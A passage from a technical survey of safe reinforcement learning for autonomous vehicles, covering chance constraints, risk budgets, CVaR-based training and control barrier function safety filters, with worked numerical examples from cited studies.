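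Many researchers avoid the memory problem by approximating the joint limit. Wachi and colleagues report that most earlier work does this, often using the stricter limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. This substitute can rank policies wrongly. In an example from Schmid and colleagues, one policy has a 10% chance of becoming unsafe at the first of three steps and staying unsafe, while another has a 20% chance of becoming unsafe at the last step. Their expected numbers of unsafe steps are 0.3 and 0.2, so the substitute ranks the second policy as safer even though it is twice as likely to fail.

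### Counting unsafe trips

To apply a chance constraint during training, an algorithm needs an estimate of the current policy's probability of a violation. In *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021) simulate M trajectories with random disturbances, count the m that stay safe throughout, and estimate the safe probability pₛ as m/M.

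The standard error of such an estimate is √(p(1 − p)/M), where p is the true probability of a violation. With M = 4,096 trajectories and p equal to a limit of 0.1, the standard error is 0.0047, about 5% of the limit. With p equal to a limit of 0.001, it is about 0.0005, half the limit, because only about four trajectories are unsafe on average. A policy with twice the permitted violation rate would produce four or fewer unsafe trajectories about 9% of the time and so appear to comply. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the 0.001 limit would take about 100,000 trajectories per estimate.

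*Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts the trajectories by how close each came to violating the constraint, or how large its violation was, and tests the one at the required rank. For a limit of 0.001 and 4,096 trajectories, that is roughly the fifth worst. This version of the count also measures how far the policy is from complying, for instance in metres, but the result still depends on a handful of trajectories.

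### From a count to a gradient

Training requires both an estimate of the safe probability and its gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to raise that probability. The count doesn't provide a usable gradient because it sums an indicator function, which is 1 if the gap to the car in front is above 2 metres and 0 otherwise. The indicator is 0 whether the gap is 1.5 metres or 1.6, and its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it jumps. A small change in the policy therefore usually leaves the count unchanged, so the algorithm cannot use it to determine whether the change helped.

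One solution is to replace the jump with a steep slope. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2020) uses an S-shaped curve that scores danger as 0.73 at a gap of 1.9 metres, 0.27 at 2.1 metres and almost 0 at 3 metres. Because the curve slopes near the threshold, the algorithm can calculate how much braking slightly harder now would reduce the danger a second later. It needs a differentiable model of the car's motion to do this.

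The 2021 method uses a different curve, which approximates the probability that all steps are safe:

φ(z) = (1 + b₁τ) / (1 + b₂τ·exp(−z/τ))

Here z is the gap minus 2 metres, and τ sets the steepness. For each trajectory, the algorithm multiplies the values of φ over all the steps. One clearly unsafe step makes the product nearly zero, just as one unsafe step makes the whole trajectory count as unsafe. The average of these products over many trajectories approximates pₛ, and under mild conditions its gradient approaches the true gradient of pₛ as τ shrinks to zero. Peng and colleagues use the smooth curve only for the gradient and still estimate pₛ by counting safe trajectories.

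With the paper's car-following settings (τ = 0.001, b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0.45), φ falls from about 1 at a gap of 2 metres to nearly 0 at 1.98 metres. This closely matches the indicator, but only trajectories whose smallest gap falls within those two centimetres contribute noticeably to the gradient. A trajectory that gets as close as 1.5 metres is more dangerous but contributes almost nothing. A larger τ would draw on more trajectories but match the true probability less closely.

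A policy that chooses its actions at random can be trained without replacing the indicator with a smooth curve. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believe to be the first explicit gradient formulas for constraints of this type. Their approach makes the actions in safe trajectories more likely, which requires the probability of each action but not the slope of the indicator. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out a difficulty with the simplest version, in which a trajectory changes the policy only if all its steps were safe. At a violation rate of 0.001, about 4,092 of 4,096 trajectories change the policy in directions that almost cancel out. Lu and Yi instead make the actions in violating trajectories less likely. This gives a gradient estimate with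 the same average and less noise, but the estimate then depends entirely on about four trajectories.

### The penalty weight as a thermostat

With an estimate of pₛ and its gradient, an algorithm can improve reward and safety together. Each update moves the policy's parameters in the direction

∇J + λ·∇pₛ

where J is the expected reward and λ is the weight on safety. Peng and colleagues noticed that fixed-penalty methods and Lagrange multipliers differ only in how they set λ, and like Stooke and colleagues they treat it as the output of a controller. They write Δ = (1 − δ) − pₛ for the shortfall in safety.

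The fixed-penalty method here subtracts ½·K_P·Δ² from the objective whenever the shortfall Δ is positive, which makes the weight λ = K_P·Δ. This is proportional control, which is known to stop short of its target. If the shortfall is zero, λ is also zero, and the penalty no longer discourages the policy from trading safety for reward. Suppose the right balance requires λ = 1. With K_P = 12, λ reaches 1 only when the shortfall is 1/12, so the policy settles at a safe probability of about 82% when the target is 90%. With K_P = 80, the shortfall shrinks to about 1.3 percentage points, but every one-point change in the estimated safety moves λ by 0.8, and the policy begins to oscillate.

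The Lagrange multiplier instead adds up the shortfall over all updates so far, which is integral control. It can reach the target, but it overshoots, and at a tight limit it is very slow to come back down. Suppose δ = 0.001 and the untrained policy is safe in half of the trajectories. The accumulated sum I grows by 0.499 per update and reaches about 10 after 20 updates. If every trajectory is safe from then on, Δ is −0.001, the most negative value it can take, and I takes about 10,000 updates to return to zero. During that time, the car drives far more cautiously than necessary.

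The separated proportional-integral Lagrangian method combines both kinds of control:

I ← max(0, I + K_S·Δ)

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I)

The factor K_S prevents the overshoot. It is 0 when the shortfall is above 0.2, 0.3 when the shortfall is between 0.05 and 0.2, and 1 when it is below 0.05. In the example above, the integral term I would stay at zero during the first 20 updates, while the proportional part, with K_P = 15, would still give λ a value of about 7.5 and push the policy towards safety. Control engineers call this integral separation.

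*Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, tested integral separation on five initial policies that were safe less than half the time. Without integral separation, the policies quickly became 100% safe but then earned little reward for a long time, whereas the policies trained with it kept the probability of a violation within the limit of 0.001 and earned more.

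### Two tests with a car in front

The main test of the method is a simple simulation of one car following another. The policy takes the following car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them, and outputs an acceleration between −4 and 3 m/s². The reward favours driving fast, keeping the gap small and accelerating gently. The joint chance constraint requires the gap to stay above 2 metres for 40 steps of 0.1 seconds, with δ set to 0.1 in one version and 0.001 in the other. Each update uses 4,096 simulated trajectories.

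The fixed penalty met neither limit at either weight. With K_P = 12 it earned the most reward of any method but sacrificed safety, and with K_P = 80 it oscillated. The multiplier alone, with K_I = 18, roughly met the limits but kept swinging above and below the looser one. The combined method met both limits without regular swings and earned the most reward of the methods that did so. Using the motion model, it reached the required safety in about 250 updates, at least five times faster than a version that estimated the gradient without the model.

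However, the method meets its target only approximately. Peng and colleagues repeated the test with a target of 90% for 13 combinations of settings, with five runs each. The average safe probability ranged from 88.2% to 91.6% and fell short of 90% for six of the 13. Because the method keeps the probability near the target, about as often below it as above, a designer who needs 99.9% should train for a stricter target.

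The chance-constrained actor-critic of 2020 is a simpler predecessor of this method. It counts safe trajectories to check whether the policy meets the constraint. If the policy does, the algorithm improves only the reward. Otherwise, it also reduces the expected number of unsafe steps, with a penalty weight that grows during training. Peng and colleagues compared it with five alternatives on a similar task, with 80 steps and 8,192 trajectories. The table gives the share of safe trajectories, with the reward in brackets.

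| Method | Target 90% | Target 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance-constrained actor-critic | 90.28% (50.17) | 99.88% (44.04) |
| Multiplier on expected unsafe steps | 99.72% (31.84) | 99.43% (29.89) |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 0.18% (196.10) | 0.18% (196.10) |
| Fixed penalty, weight 20 | 100.00% (43.07) | 100.00% (43.07) |
| Predictive controller | 99.41% (43.50) | 99.95% (42.15) |
| Safety filter | 91.84% (42.67) | 91.89% (42.65) |

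Doubling the fixed penalty from 10 to 20 changed the policy from almost never safe to always safe, so a designer who wanted 90% safety would have had to find a weight between those values, where safety rises steeply. The actor-critic came close to both targets. Its 99.88% is below the stricter target, but by less than the standard error of the count.

With a 90% safety target, the method that puts a multiplier on expected unsafe steps was far safer than required and earned much less reward. The paper attributes this to the substitute limit, which is stricter than the real one. That cannot be the whole explanation, because with the 99.9% target the same method became less safe and failed to meet even the substitute limit. The method also learned without the motion model, which made its training slower and noisier.

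At the stricter target, the actor-critic earned only about 2% more reward than the fixed penalty of 20, which had no unsafe trajectories. A chance constraint is mainly useful when the designer is willing to accept some violations, and few people would accept them in one trip out of ten.

Peng and colleagues also tried the 2021 method on a small wheeled robot, with a required safe probability of 99% over ten seconds. They trained the policy in simulation, then tested it on the real robot in five scenarios with a second robot, which blocked its way or steered towards it in two of them. The policy avoided a collision in all five, but five runs are far too few to check a 99% requirement. The second robot also transmitted its current motion, so the policy did not have to perceive it.

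### One in a thousand, 900 times an hour

A violation probability of 0.1% sounds small, but in the car-following test it applies to a window of only four seconds. An hour contains 900 such windows. If the policy just meets the limit in every window, the expected number of windows with a violation is

900 × 0.001 = 0.9 per hour

If the windows were independent, the car would have at least one violation in 59% of hours. With δ = 0.1, it would have about 90 violations per hour.

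This calculation assumes that the windows do not overlap and that the limit holds in each one, even though a real window begins in whatever state the previous one ended. It counts a violation twice if the violation continues into the next window. A violation is a gap of 2 metres or less, so 0.9 per hour is the rate of such gaps, not of collisions.

The true rate in traffic could also be much higher than the simulated 0.1%, because the simulation almost never includes an emergency stop, which is the event drivers keep their distance for. The random changes in the speed of the car in front are small and independent from one step to the next, so over four seconds they typically add up to only about half a metre per second. An emergency stop would require about twenty extreme values in a row.

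A limit on crashes would need a far smaller δ. At an average of 40 km/h, the American figure of 829,000 km per police-reported crash equals nearly 21,000 hours of driving, or 19 million windows. A policy that only matched this record would therefore need a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁸. For each update, an algorithm would have to simulate about 76 million trajectories to average four violations, the same average as in the test with δ = 0.001.

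### Certifying a policy before choosing it

Another weakness of counting is that an algorithm that tries many policies and picks the one with the best count will tend to pick a lucky one. Testing every policy separately does not solve this, because the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Lu and Yi avoid the problem with what they call Bellman distributional certificates, which apply to budget limits.

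They add the remaining budget b to the state. Each action subtracts its discounted cost from b, and the trip counts as a violation once b falls below zero. To keep the number of values finite, they round the initial budget down and every cost up, and reserve a little of the budget for costs after the end of the calculation. These approximations all err towards caution. The probability q of a violation then follows a recursion of the kind that ordinary reinforcement learning uses for rewards:

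q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a)·q(s′, b − w, h + 1)

Here h is the time step, a is the policy's action, w is its rounded cost, and the sum covers all possible next states s′. At the end, q is 1 if the budget is below zero and 0 otherwise.

Suppose, for example, that a car is allowed one close pass of a cyclist per trip, two cyclists lie ahead, and each pass is close with probability 0.2. If the first pass is close, the remaining budget is 0 and the probability of a violation is 0.2. If the first pass is not close, the probability is 0, because a close second pass would stay within the budget. At the start, q is therefore 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.04.

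In practice, the probability of 0.2 is unknown. The algorithm samples each combination of state and action n times and forms a confidence set, which contains every set of transition probabilities reasonably compatible with the samples. At each step of the recursion, it uses the worst member of the confidence set. With two states, one action, 95% confidence and 1,600 samples of each combination, an observed frequency of 0.2 gives a confidence set that extends to about 0.25. The certificate is then 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06, so the policy would pass a limit of 0.1 but fail a limit of 0.05, even though its true violation probability is 0.04.

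The confidence sets describe the traffic, not the policy, so the same samples work for every policy, remaining budget and time step. If all the sets contain the true probabilities, every certificate is valid, including the one for a policy the algorithm chose after seeing the data.

Lu and Yi prove that the total number of samples needed is, up to constants and logarithms,

|S|·|A|·( 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) )

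where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the tolerated loss of reward, and ρ is a safety margin below δ. They also prove that no method of this type can do fundamentally better in the worst case. For a δ of 0.001, the margin must be smaller still. With ρ = 0.0005 and γ = 0.99, the safety term alone comes to 400 million samples for each combination of state and action. Rare violations may in fact be cheaper to certify than this, because the hardest cases in the proof have violation probabilities of around 20%.

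The guarantee also depends on assumptions that are hard to satisfy in traffic. The algorithm must be able to sample any action in any state, which is possible in a simulator but not on a street. Each action may lead to only a small, fixed number of next states, and the total number of states must be finite. Dividing each of the 26 numbers in Hu and colleagues' left-turn task into ten levels would give 10²⁶ states. Finally, the theory assumes a planning oracle, a solver that finds a near-optimal policy among those with a valid certificate. Lu and Yi show that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even when the outcome of every action is known, so no efficient general method is known.

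The proposed safeguard is different for policies that learn directly from trajectories. After training, the algorithm tests the policy on fresh trajectories and returns "unresolved" if the result is not clearly below the limit. With δ = 0.001, ρ = 0.0005 and 95% confidence, the sample-size formula requires about 30 million test trajectories, because it uses a general-purpose bound that ignores how little the count of a rare event varies. A standard binomial test would need only tens of thousands.

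Lu and Yi tested the certificates on small artificial problems and on a battery in a simulated power grid, but not on driving. In the grid test, the probability of overloading the lines beyond a set budget had to stay below 15%. With 5,000 samples per combination of state and action, the algorithm found the best permitted policy in all 60 trials. A limit on average cost strict enough to guarantee the same 15% ruled that policy out, but the best policy within that limit earned only 0.2% less.

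## Risk budgets and limits on the worst outcomes

Researchers use "risk-bounded" in two senses. Some planners cap the probability of any failure over the whole plan and divide this risk budget among the plan's steps. This is one way to enforce a joint chance constraint, and it treats every failure as equally bad. Other methods limit the average severity of the worst outcomes, so a severe failure counts for more than a slight one.

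### How the risk of a plan adds up

Suppose a car plans several steps ahead, and let r(s) be the probability of a collision in state s. The execution risk ER(s) is the probability of at least one collision between state s and the end of the plan. Alyassi and Khonji (2023), in *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path*, derive a recursion for it. The car stays safe only if it avoids a collision now and then avoids one from the next state onwards:

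1 − ER(sₖ) = (1 − r(sₖ)) · Σ T(sₖ₊₁)·(1 − ER(sₖ₊₁))

Here T(sₖ₊₁) is the probability that the planned action leads to the next state sₖ₊₁, and the sum covers all possible next states. These probabilities add up to 1, so the equation becomes

ER(sₖ) = r(sₖ) + (1 − r(sₖ)) · Σ T(sₖ₊₁)·ER(sₖ₊₁)

At the last step, the execution risk (ER) equals r. The planner computes ER backwards from there and accepts the plan if ER at the start is no more than the risk budget Δ.

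Suppose a left turn passes through three states with collision probabilities of 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.2%. The execution risk is 0.2% in the last state, 0.4% + 0.996 × 0.2% = 0.599% in the second, and 0.1% + 0.999 × 0.599% = 0.699% in the first. The turn meets a risk budget of 1% but not one of 0.5%.

Because the recursion averages over next states, a plan can take more risk on an unlikely branch. With a budget of 0.1%, a manoeuvre with a 1% collision risk is acceptable if the car needs it in only one case in twenty, since it then contributes 0.05% to the plan's total risk.

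The derivation assumes that the state contains everything that links one step's risk to the next. If the car's estimate of its own position is off by half a metre, the error will probably last for many steps. If the state leaves out this error, the model treats each step as an independent chance of a collision and counts the same danger repeatedly.

### Dividing the budget

A simpler approach, risk allocation, gives each step its own limit δₜ. By the union bound (Boole's inequality), the probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' individual failure probabilities. So if the limits δₜ add up to Δ and every step meets its own limit, the whole plan meets the budget.

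Schmid and colleagues note that this method is conservative, especially over long horizons. If a planner splits a budget of 10% equally among 40 steps, the true probability of failure can reach 9.5% when failures at different steps are independent, but only 0.25% when the same trips fail at every step. Traffic is often closer to the second case, because a car that is too close to a cyclist is usually still too close a tenth of a second later. Dividing the same manoeuvre into shorter steps therefore makes the bound more conservative.

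Dividing the risk budget equally also wastes the shares given to harmless steps. If only five of the 40 steps carry any risk, seven-eighths of the budget goes unused. An uneven allocation could instead give each of those five steps 2%.

A planner that computes execution risk directly doesn't have to divide the risk budget in advance, but finding the best plan is NP-hard. Alyassi and Khonji express the problem as an integer linear program. Its main variables are the probabilities that the car reaches a given state at a given time without a collision and then takes a given action. Execution risk is a weighted sum of these variables, and additional yes-or-no variables make the car choose a single action in each state.

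Merging identical states makes the search much smaller. On a simulated highway with six other cars, planning six steps ahead required 20,576 nodes, compared with about 32 million in a tree of every possible history. Even so, the exact solution took 4.2 seconds with a 5% risk budget, and planning seven steps ahead took 20.6 seconds, both too slow for a car that must react within a fraction of a second.

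### A left turn with a budget of 0.1%

*Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2019) applies a search method called RAO* to an unprotected left turn in the CARLA simulator. RAO* builds a tree of the car's possible manoeuvres and the other drivers' likely responses, and cuts off branches whose execution risk exceeds the budget. It then selects the remaining plan with the lowest expected cost. An earlier driving application assumed that the planner knew how likely each response was, an assumption that *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes as a restriction for real-world problems. Huang and colleagues' planner instead estimates these probabilities while driving.

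In the test, an oncoming car either continues at speed or slows down to yield. Several people drove the car by remote control 100 times, which gave the planner an average path and a spread for each manoeuvre. During the turn, the planner compares the oncoming car's recent movement with both patterns and updates the probability that the car is yielding.

Each planner had 1,000 trials. The planner that always assumed the other driver would yield completed only 56.8% of its turns without a collision, in an average of 4.80 seconds. The planner that watched for braking completed 82.1% without a collision, in an average of 8.87 seconds. A cautious planner that always treated the two manoeuvres as equally likely had no collisions but took an average of 9.60 seconds. The planner that inferred the driver's intention, with a risk budget of 0.1%, also had no collisions and took an average of 8.64 seconds.

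So inferring the intention saved about a second per turn with no visible loss of safety. However, 1,000 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 0.3%, so they do not confirm that the planner met the 0.1% limit. A lane-change test among three other cars had a looser limit of 1%, and the planner collided in 0.2% of trials.

The limit is only as reliable as the predictions behind it. The system identified the oncoming driver's manoeuvre correctly in 96.2% of cases, and its prediction of the car's position 4.8 seconds ahead was off by an average of two metres. The planner also assumed perfect perception. To save time, it ignored any future with a probability below 0.01% at a given step, which removed about 90% of possible futures. Ten ignored futures could together account for nearly all of the 0.1% budget.

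Another difficulty with budgets is that the car replans constantly, and each new plan gets a new budget. *Multi-Agent Chance-Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path with Application to Risk-Aware Intelligent Intersection* (Khonji, Alyassi and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect at a simulated intersection where a central controller decides when automated cars may enter. With a budget of 0.01% per plan, 110 cars passed per minute when each plan covered one second, and 95 when each covered three. Raising the budget for one-second plans to 1% increased the flow to 156 cars per minute.

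These small risks add up, as with the four-second windows in the car-following test. A controller that used its full risk budget every second could cause an expected 0.36 collisions per hour at a limit of 0.01%, and 36 at a limit of 1%.

### Measuring how bad the worst outcomes are

A budget on the probability of failure doesn't distinguish between brushing a wing mirror and hitting a pedestrian at full speed. To account for severity, let L be a loss, such as the car's stopping distance minus the distance available, in metres. A negative L means there is room to spare.

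The value at risk at level δ, VaR_δ(L), is the smallest value that the loss exceeds with probability at most δ. The conditional value at risk, CVaR, is the average loss in the worst fraction δ of cases:

CVaR_δ(L) = (1/δ) ∫₀^δ VaR_u(L) du

A limit on CVaR implies the corresponding chance constraint. CVaR_δ(L) is the average of VaR_u(L) over u from 0 to δ. As u grows, VaR_u(L) stays the same or falls, because a larger worst fraction includes milder outcomes, so the average is at least VaR_δ(L). If CVaR_δ(L) ≤ 0, then VaR_δ(L) ≤ 0, which means by definition that P[L > 0] ≤ δ.

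The reverse is not true. Suppose a car has just enough free road to stop, and there is a 0.0005 probability that a pedestrian steps out and shortens that road by 12 metres. The car can meet a chance constraint with δ = 0.001 without slowing down, because the probability of a shortfall is below the limit.

Now suppose the car keeps an extra margin of m metres. The loss is 12 − m if the pedestrian steps out and −m if she does not. The worst 0.001 of cases consists of the 0.0005 in which she steps out and an equal share in which she doesn't, so

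CVaR₀.₀₀₁(L) = ½(12 − m) + ½(−m) = 6 − m

The car needs a margin of 6 metres to bring this down to zero. If the pedestrian removed 24 metres, the car would need a margin of 12 metres, but the chance constraint would still require no margin.

This margin reduces the harm but does not prevent the collision. If the car brakes immediately from 50 km/h at 6 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at about 43 km/h with no margin and 31 km/h with the 6-metre margin. Only the full 12 metres avoids the impact. The CVaR constraint requires all 12 metres when δ is 0.0005 or less, while the chance constraint requires no margin until δ drops below 0.0005 and then requires all 12.

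*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the integral and a second formula, which averages all outcomes at least as bad as the value at risk. The two formulas give the same result for smooth distributions but not in the pedestrian example. Without a margin, the value at risk there is 0 and every trip is at least that bad, so the second formula averages over all trips and gives a required margin of 6 millimetres.

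### Learning the whole distribution

An ordinary critic predicts the average return (total future reward) of each action. Distributional reinforcement learning trains the critic to predict the full probability distribution of returns, written Z(s, a). This is useful when crashes are possible. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) explains that returns then tend to form separate peaks, high for good driving and low for unsafe driving. The average may fall between the peaks and not match the return of any real trip.

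Li and colleagues represent the distribution by 32 quantiles. The quantile at fraction τ is the value q that the return falls below with probability τ. To learn it, the network pays a penalty of τ per unit of error when the actual return is above q, and 1 − τ when it is below. If F(q) is the probability of a return below q, the average penalty is smallest when

τ·(1 − F(q)) = (1 − τ)·F(q)

which simplifies to F(q) = τ. For the 10% quantile, predicting too high a return therefore costs nine times as much as predicting too low a one, and this pushes the prediction down into the tail. (In practice, the method smooths the penalty for small errors.)

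The critic can learn after each step, without waiting for the trip to end. The algorithm forms a target by combining the reward just received with the discounted return distribution predicted for the next state. It then compares each quantile of this target with each of the critic's current predictions, and adjusts the predictions.

The policy then learns to choose actions with the highest CVaR of return, where the worst outcomes are the lowest returns. Li and colleagues set the CVaR level, β, to 0.25. If the 32 quantiles are evenly spaced, the CVaR is the average of the lowest eight.

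Suppose turning now earns a reward of 50, or −50 if the car crashes, while waiting earns a certain 40. If p is the probability of a crash, turning earns 50 − 100p on average, so an ordinary policy turns whenever p is below 10%. In the worst quarter of cases, turning earns 50 − 400p on average, so the risk-sensitive policy turns only if p is below 2.5%. In this example, training on the worst quarter of cases has the same effect as quadrupling the reward lost in a crash, from 100 to 400.

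### Two tests at intersections without traffic lights

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses "risk" in a looser sense, limiting expected cost with a Lagrange multiplier instead of using CVaR. (Hu and colleagues also limit an average, in their case of predicted cost combined with the model's uncertainty.) The cost is calculated by predicting the paths of nearby vehicles and checking whether their slightly enlarged outlines overlap with the car's. If a second critic's estimate of an action's expected cost is above the limit, the algorithm adjusts the action up to 50 times to bring the estimate below it.

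The team trained each policy for 10,000 episodes in a simulated four-way intersection, then tested it on 500 left turns, 500 straight crossings and 500 right turns. On left turns, the full method collided or left the road in 2.8% of episodes, compared with 17.4% for a standard learner with a Lagrange multiplier. In 1.4% of episodes the full method froze, meaning it neither crashed nor arrived within 25 seconds.

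Most of the improvement came from a better network for interpreting the surrounding traffic. A learner with neither this network nor the risk component had a collision rate of 20.4%. Adding the network alone reduced it to 4.8%, while adding the risk component alone reduced it only to 13.2%. With the network in place, adding the risk component lowered the collision rate further to 2.8% but raised the share of frozen episodes from zero to 1.4%. Collision rates varied by one to two percentage points between training runs, so the size of this further reduction in collisions is uncertain.

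Li and colleagues trained on CVaR in a similar simulated intersection. They tested the policies on mixed trips and on left turns through traffic that was 50% denser. A violation is a collision or a breach of a traffic rule. The full system adds a barrier-based filter, but the table shows only policies without that filter.

| What the policy optimises | Violations, mixed trips | Violations, dense left turn | Frozen, dense left turn |
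|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 21.1% | 35.3% | 3.3% |
| Average return, several critics | 15.2% | 28.5% | 4.5% |
| Average return, distributional critic | 14.6% | 21.6% | 7.1% |
| Average return with a limit on average cost | 12.4% | 23.1% | 9.4% |
| Worst quarter of returns, five distributional critics | 10.1% | 15.5% | 1.2% |

The policy trained on the worst quarter of outcomes had the fewest violations and seldom froze. The state-dependent multiplier λ(s), which the study included only for comparison, had a 22.3% violation rate in the dense left turn. However, no other row in the table differs from the last only in its use of CVaR, so the table does not show how much of the improvement is due to CVaR. Each policy was also trained only three times, and the results varied considerably between runs.

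The team tested CVaR more directly by varying β from 0.1 to 1. Violations were more frequent at β = 1, which optimises the average outcome. At very low values, the policy treated ordinary situations as dangerous and froze. These results support training on the worst outcomes, although a violation rate of 15.5% is far too high for a real street.

### Objections to training on the tail

Tail estimates, like counts of rare violations, depend on very few samples. At a level of 0.001, CVaR depends on roughly the four worst trips in a batch of 4,096. In the pedestrian example, the correct margin is 6 metres, but 13% of such batches would contain no pedestrian and give a margin of zero. Another 15% would contain four or more pedestrians and give 12 metres or slightly less.

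Averaging over the worst quarter avoids this problem by using far more data, but it gives less weight to the rarest events. With 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest is at a probability of about 1.6%. If the critic fits the quantiles exactly, a crash less likely than that has no effect on any of them. Li and colleagues also train five critics on different random samples of the data and treat differences between their estimates as a sign of uncertainty. This helps in unfamiliar situations, but the critics may still give similar estimates for an accident that is missing from all of their training data.

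Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that CVaR reduces the distribution to a single number that is sensitive to noise. They propose comparing actions across the whole distribution. For each quantile, they take the best value that any action achieves, and they score each action by its average distance from this ideal. But no action can exceed the ideal at any quantile, so the average distance equals the ideal's average minus the action's average. If all actions share the same normalisation, as the description suggests, comparing two scores is the same as comparing two average returns. Average returns are less sensitive to noise than CVaR, but they give the worst outcomes no extra weight.

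A second objection is that a risk-averse objective is still not a constraint. In the example where waiting always earns a reward of 40, the policy trained on the worst quarter of outcomes still turns when the probability of a crash is 2%. A designer can instead limit the CVaR of a safety loss. This would guarantee the chance constraint if the car's estimate of the tail were exact, but a learned estimate provides no such guarantee. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their policy has no formal guarantee without the filter.

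Caution can also leave the car standing still. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that a policy that strictly puts safety first may give up substantial progress for a negligible gain in clearance. They therefore treat two actions as equally safe when their scores differ by less than a set tolerance, and use lower-priority goals to choose between them. Li and colleagues penalise the remaining distance to the destination at every step, so a long wait also counts as a bad outcome. A limit on a safety loss alone does not discourage waiting, because a stopped car with plenty of free road ahead satisfies it.

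Khonji and colleagues observed this problem in a test with a car waiting to turn left across an endless stream of traffic. When the controller maximised only the flow of cars, the waiting car never entered the intersection. After they added waiting time to the objective, it entered after the tenth round of planning. However heavily the objective weights waiting time, the car will enter only if the controller can find or create a gap that fits the risk budget.

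## Control barrier functions: correcting each action before it is carried out

A policy can meet every limit on average cost, probability or tail risk and still sometimes choose a dangerous action. A safety filter can correct that action before the car carries it out, and many filters use a control barrier function (CBF) to do this.

### The nearer the boundary, the slower the approach

The method starts with a function h that measures the car's safety margin in state x. Its value is positive when the car is within the safety limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The safe set is all states with h(x) ≥ 0.

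One way to stay in this set is never to let h decrease. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier methods that in effect required this, and calls the requirement stronger than necessary. A car under such a rule could never drive up to a queue at a red light, because its distance to the last car would shrink. In theory, h only has to stop decreasing when it is exactly zero, as Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s, but this condition gives a controller no guidance until the car has reached the edge of the set.

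The modern condition lies between these two:

ḣ ≥ −α·h

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. If α is 1 per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by up to 10 metres per second, a margin of 1 metre by up to 1 metre per second, and a margin of zero not at all. (In the general form, any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero, called a class K function, can replace α·h.)

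A short calculation shows why a car that starts in the safe set then stays there. Multiply h by e^(αt) and differentiate:

d/dt ( e^(αt)·h ) = e^(αt)·(ḣ + α·h) ≥ 0

The product never decreases, so it never falls below its starting value h(0), and therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt)

The right-hand side approaches zero but never becomes negative if h(0) ≥ 0. This property is called forward invariance.

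A computer that acts in steps uses a discrete version of the condition:

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − κ)·h(xₖ), with 0 < κ ≤ 1

Each step may use up at most a fraction κ of the remaining margin, so after k steps at least (1 − κ)ᵏ of the original margin is left.

If an error pushes the car out of the safe set, h becomes negative and the condition requires it to rise, which steers the car back towards the set. Ames and colleagues regard this as a practical advantage. They also show that, for a bounded safe set and under mild assumptions, if any control rule can keep the system in the set, then h satisfies the general condition for some class K function.

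### What the filter does at each step

The filter needs a model in which the control u enters linearly:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)·u

Here f describes how the state changes without any control, and g describes the effect of the control. The rate of change of h then also has two parts, usually written L_f h and L_g h·u. At each step the filter solves a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

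minimise ‖u − u_nom‖²

subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u ≥ −α·h(x) and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

The filter takes as inputs the measured state of the car and its surroundings, the policy's nominal action u_nom, and the limits of the brakes, engine and steering. It outputs the permitted control closest to u_nom. The car applies this control for one step, and the filter then repeats the process with new measurements.

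A filter that corrects only one control input doesn't need a solver. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) describes such a filter fitted to a truck. The filter calculates the highest safe acceleration and applies the lower of that and the nominal acceleration.

When the filter can change both acceleration and steering rate, the "closest" safe action depends on how the designer weights the two. Xu and colleagues weight a change of 1 m/s² in acceleration the same as a change of about 0.32 radians per second in steering rate. With a different weighting, the same filter could swerve where it would otherwise have braked.

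Every pedestrian, vehicle and lane edge adds another inequality to the program, and sometimes no control satisfies them all. Many filters then allow small violations with a large penalty in the objective, so that the solver always returns a control, but this turns the hard constraint into a soft one. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) makes only the performance goal soft, so its cruise controller may fall short of the driver's chosen speed but must satisfy the barrier condition.

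### A model of the car and its usual barriers

Filters for city driving often use the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. Its state consists of the position (p_x, p_y), the heading θ, the speed v and the steering angle φ. The controls are the acceleration u and the steering rate ω. The equations are

ṗ_x = v·cos(θ + β), ṗ_y = v·sin(θ + β)

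θ̇ = (v/ℓ_r)·sin β, v̇ = u, φ̇ = ω

The angle β between the car's heading and its direction of travel satisfies tan β = (ℓ_r/ℓ)·tan φ, where ℓ is the distance between the axles and ℓ_r is the distance from the rear axle to the reference point.

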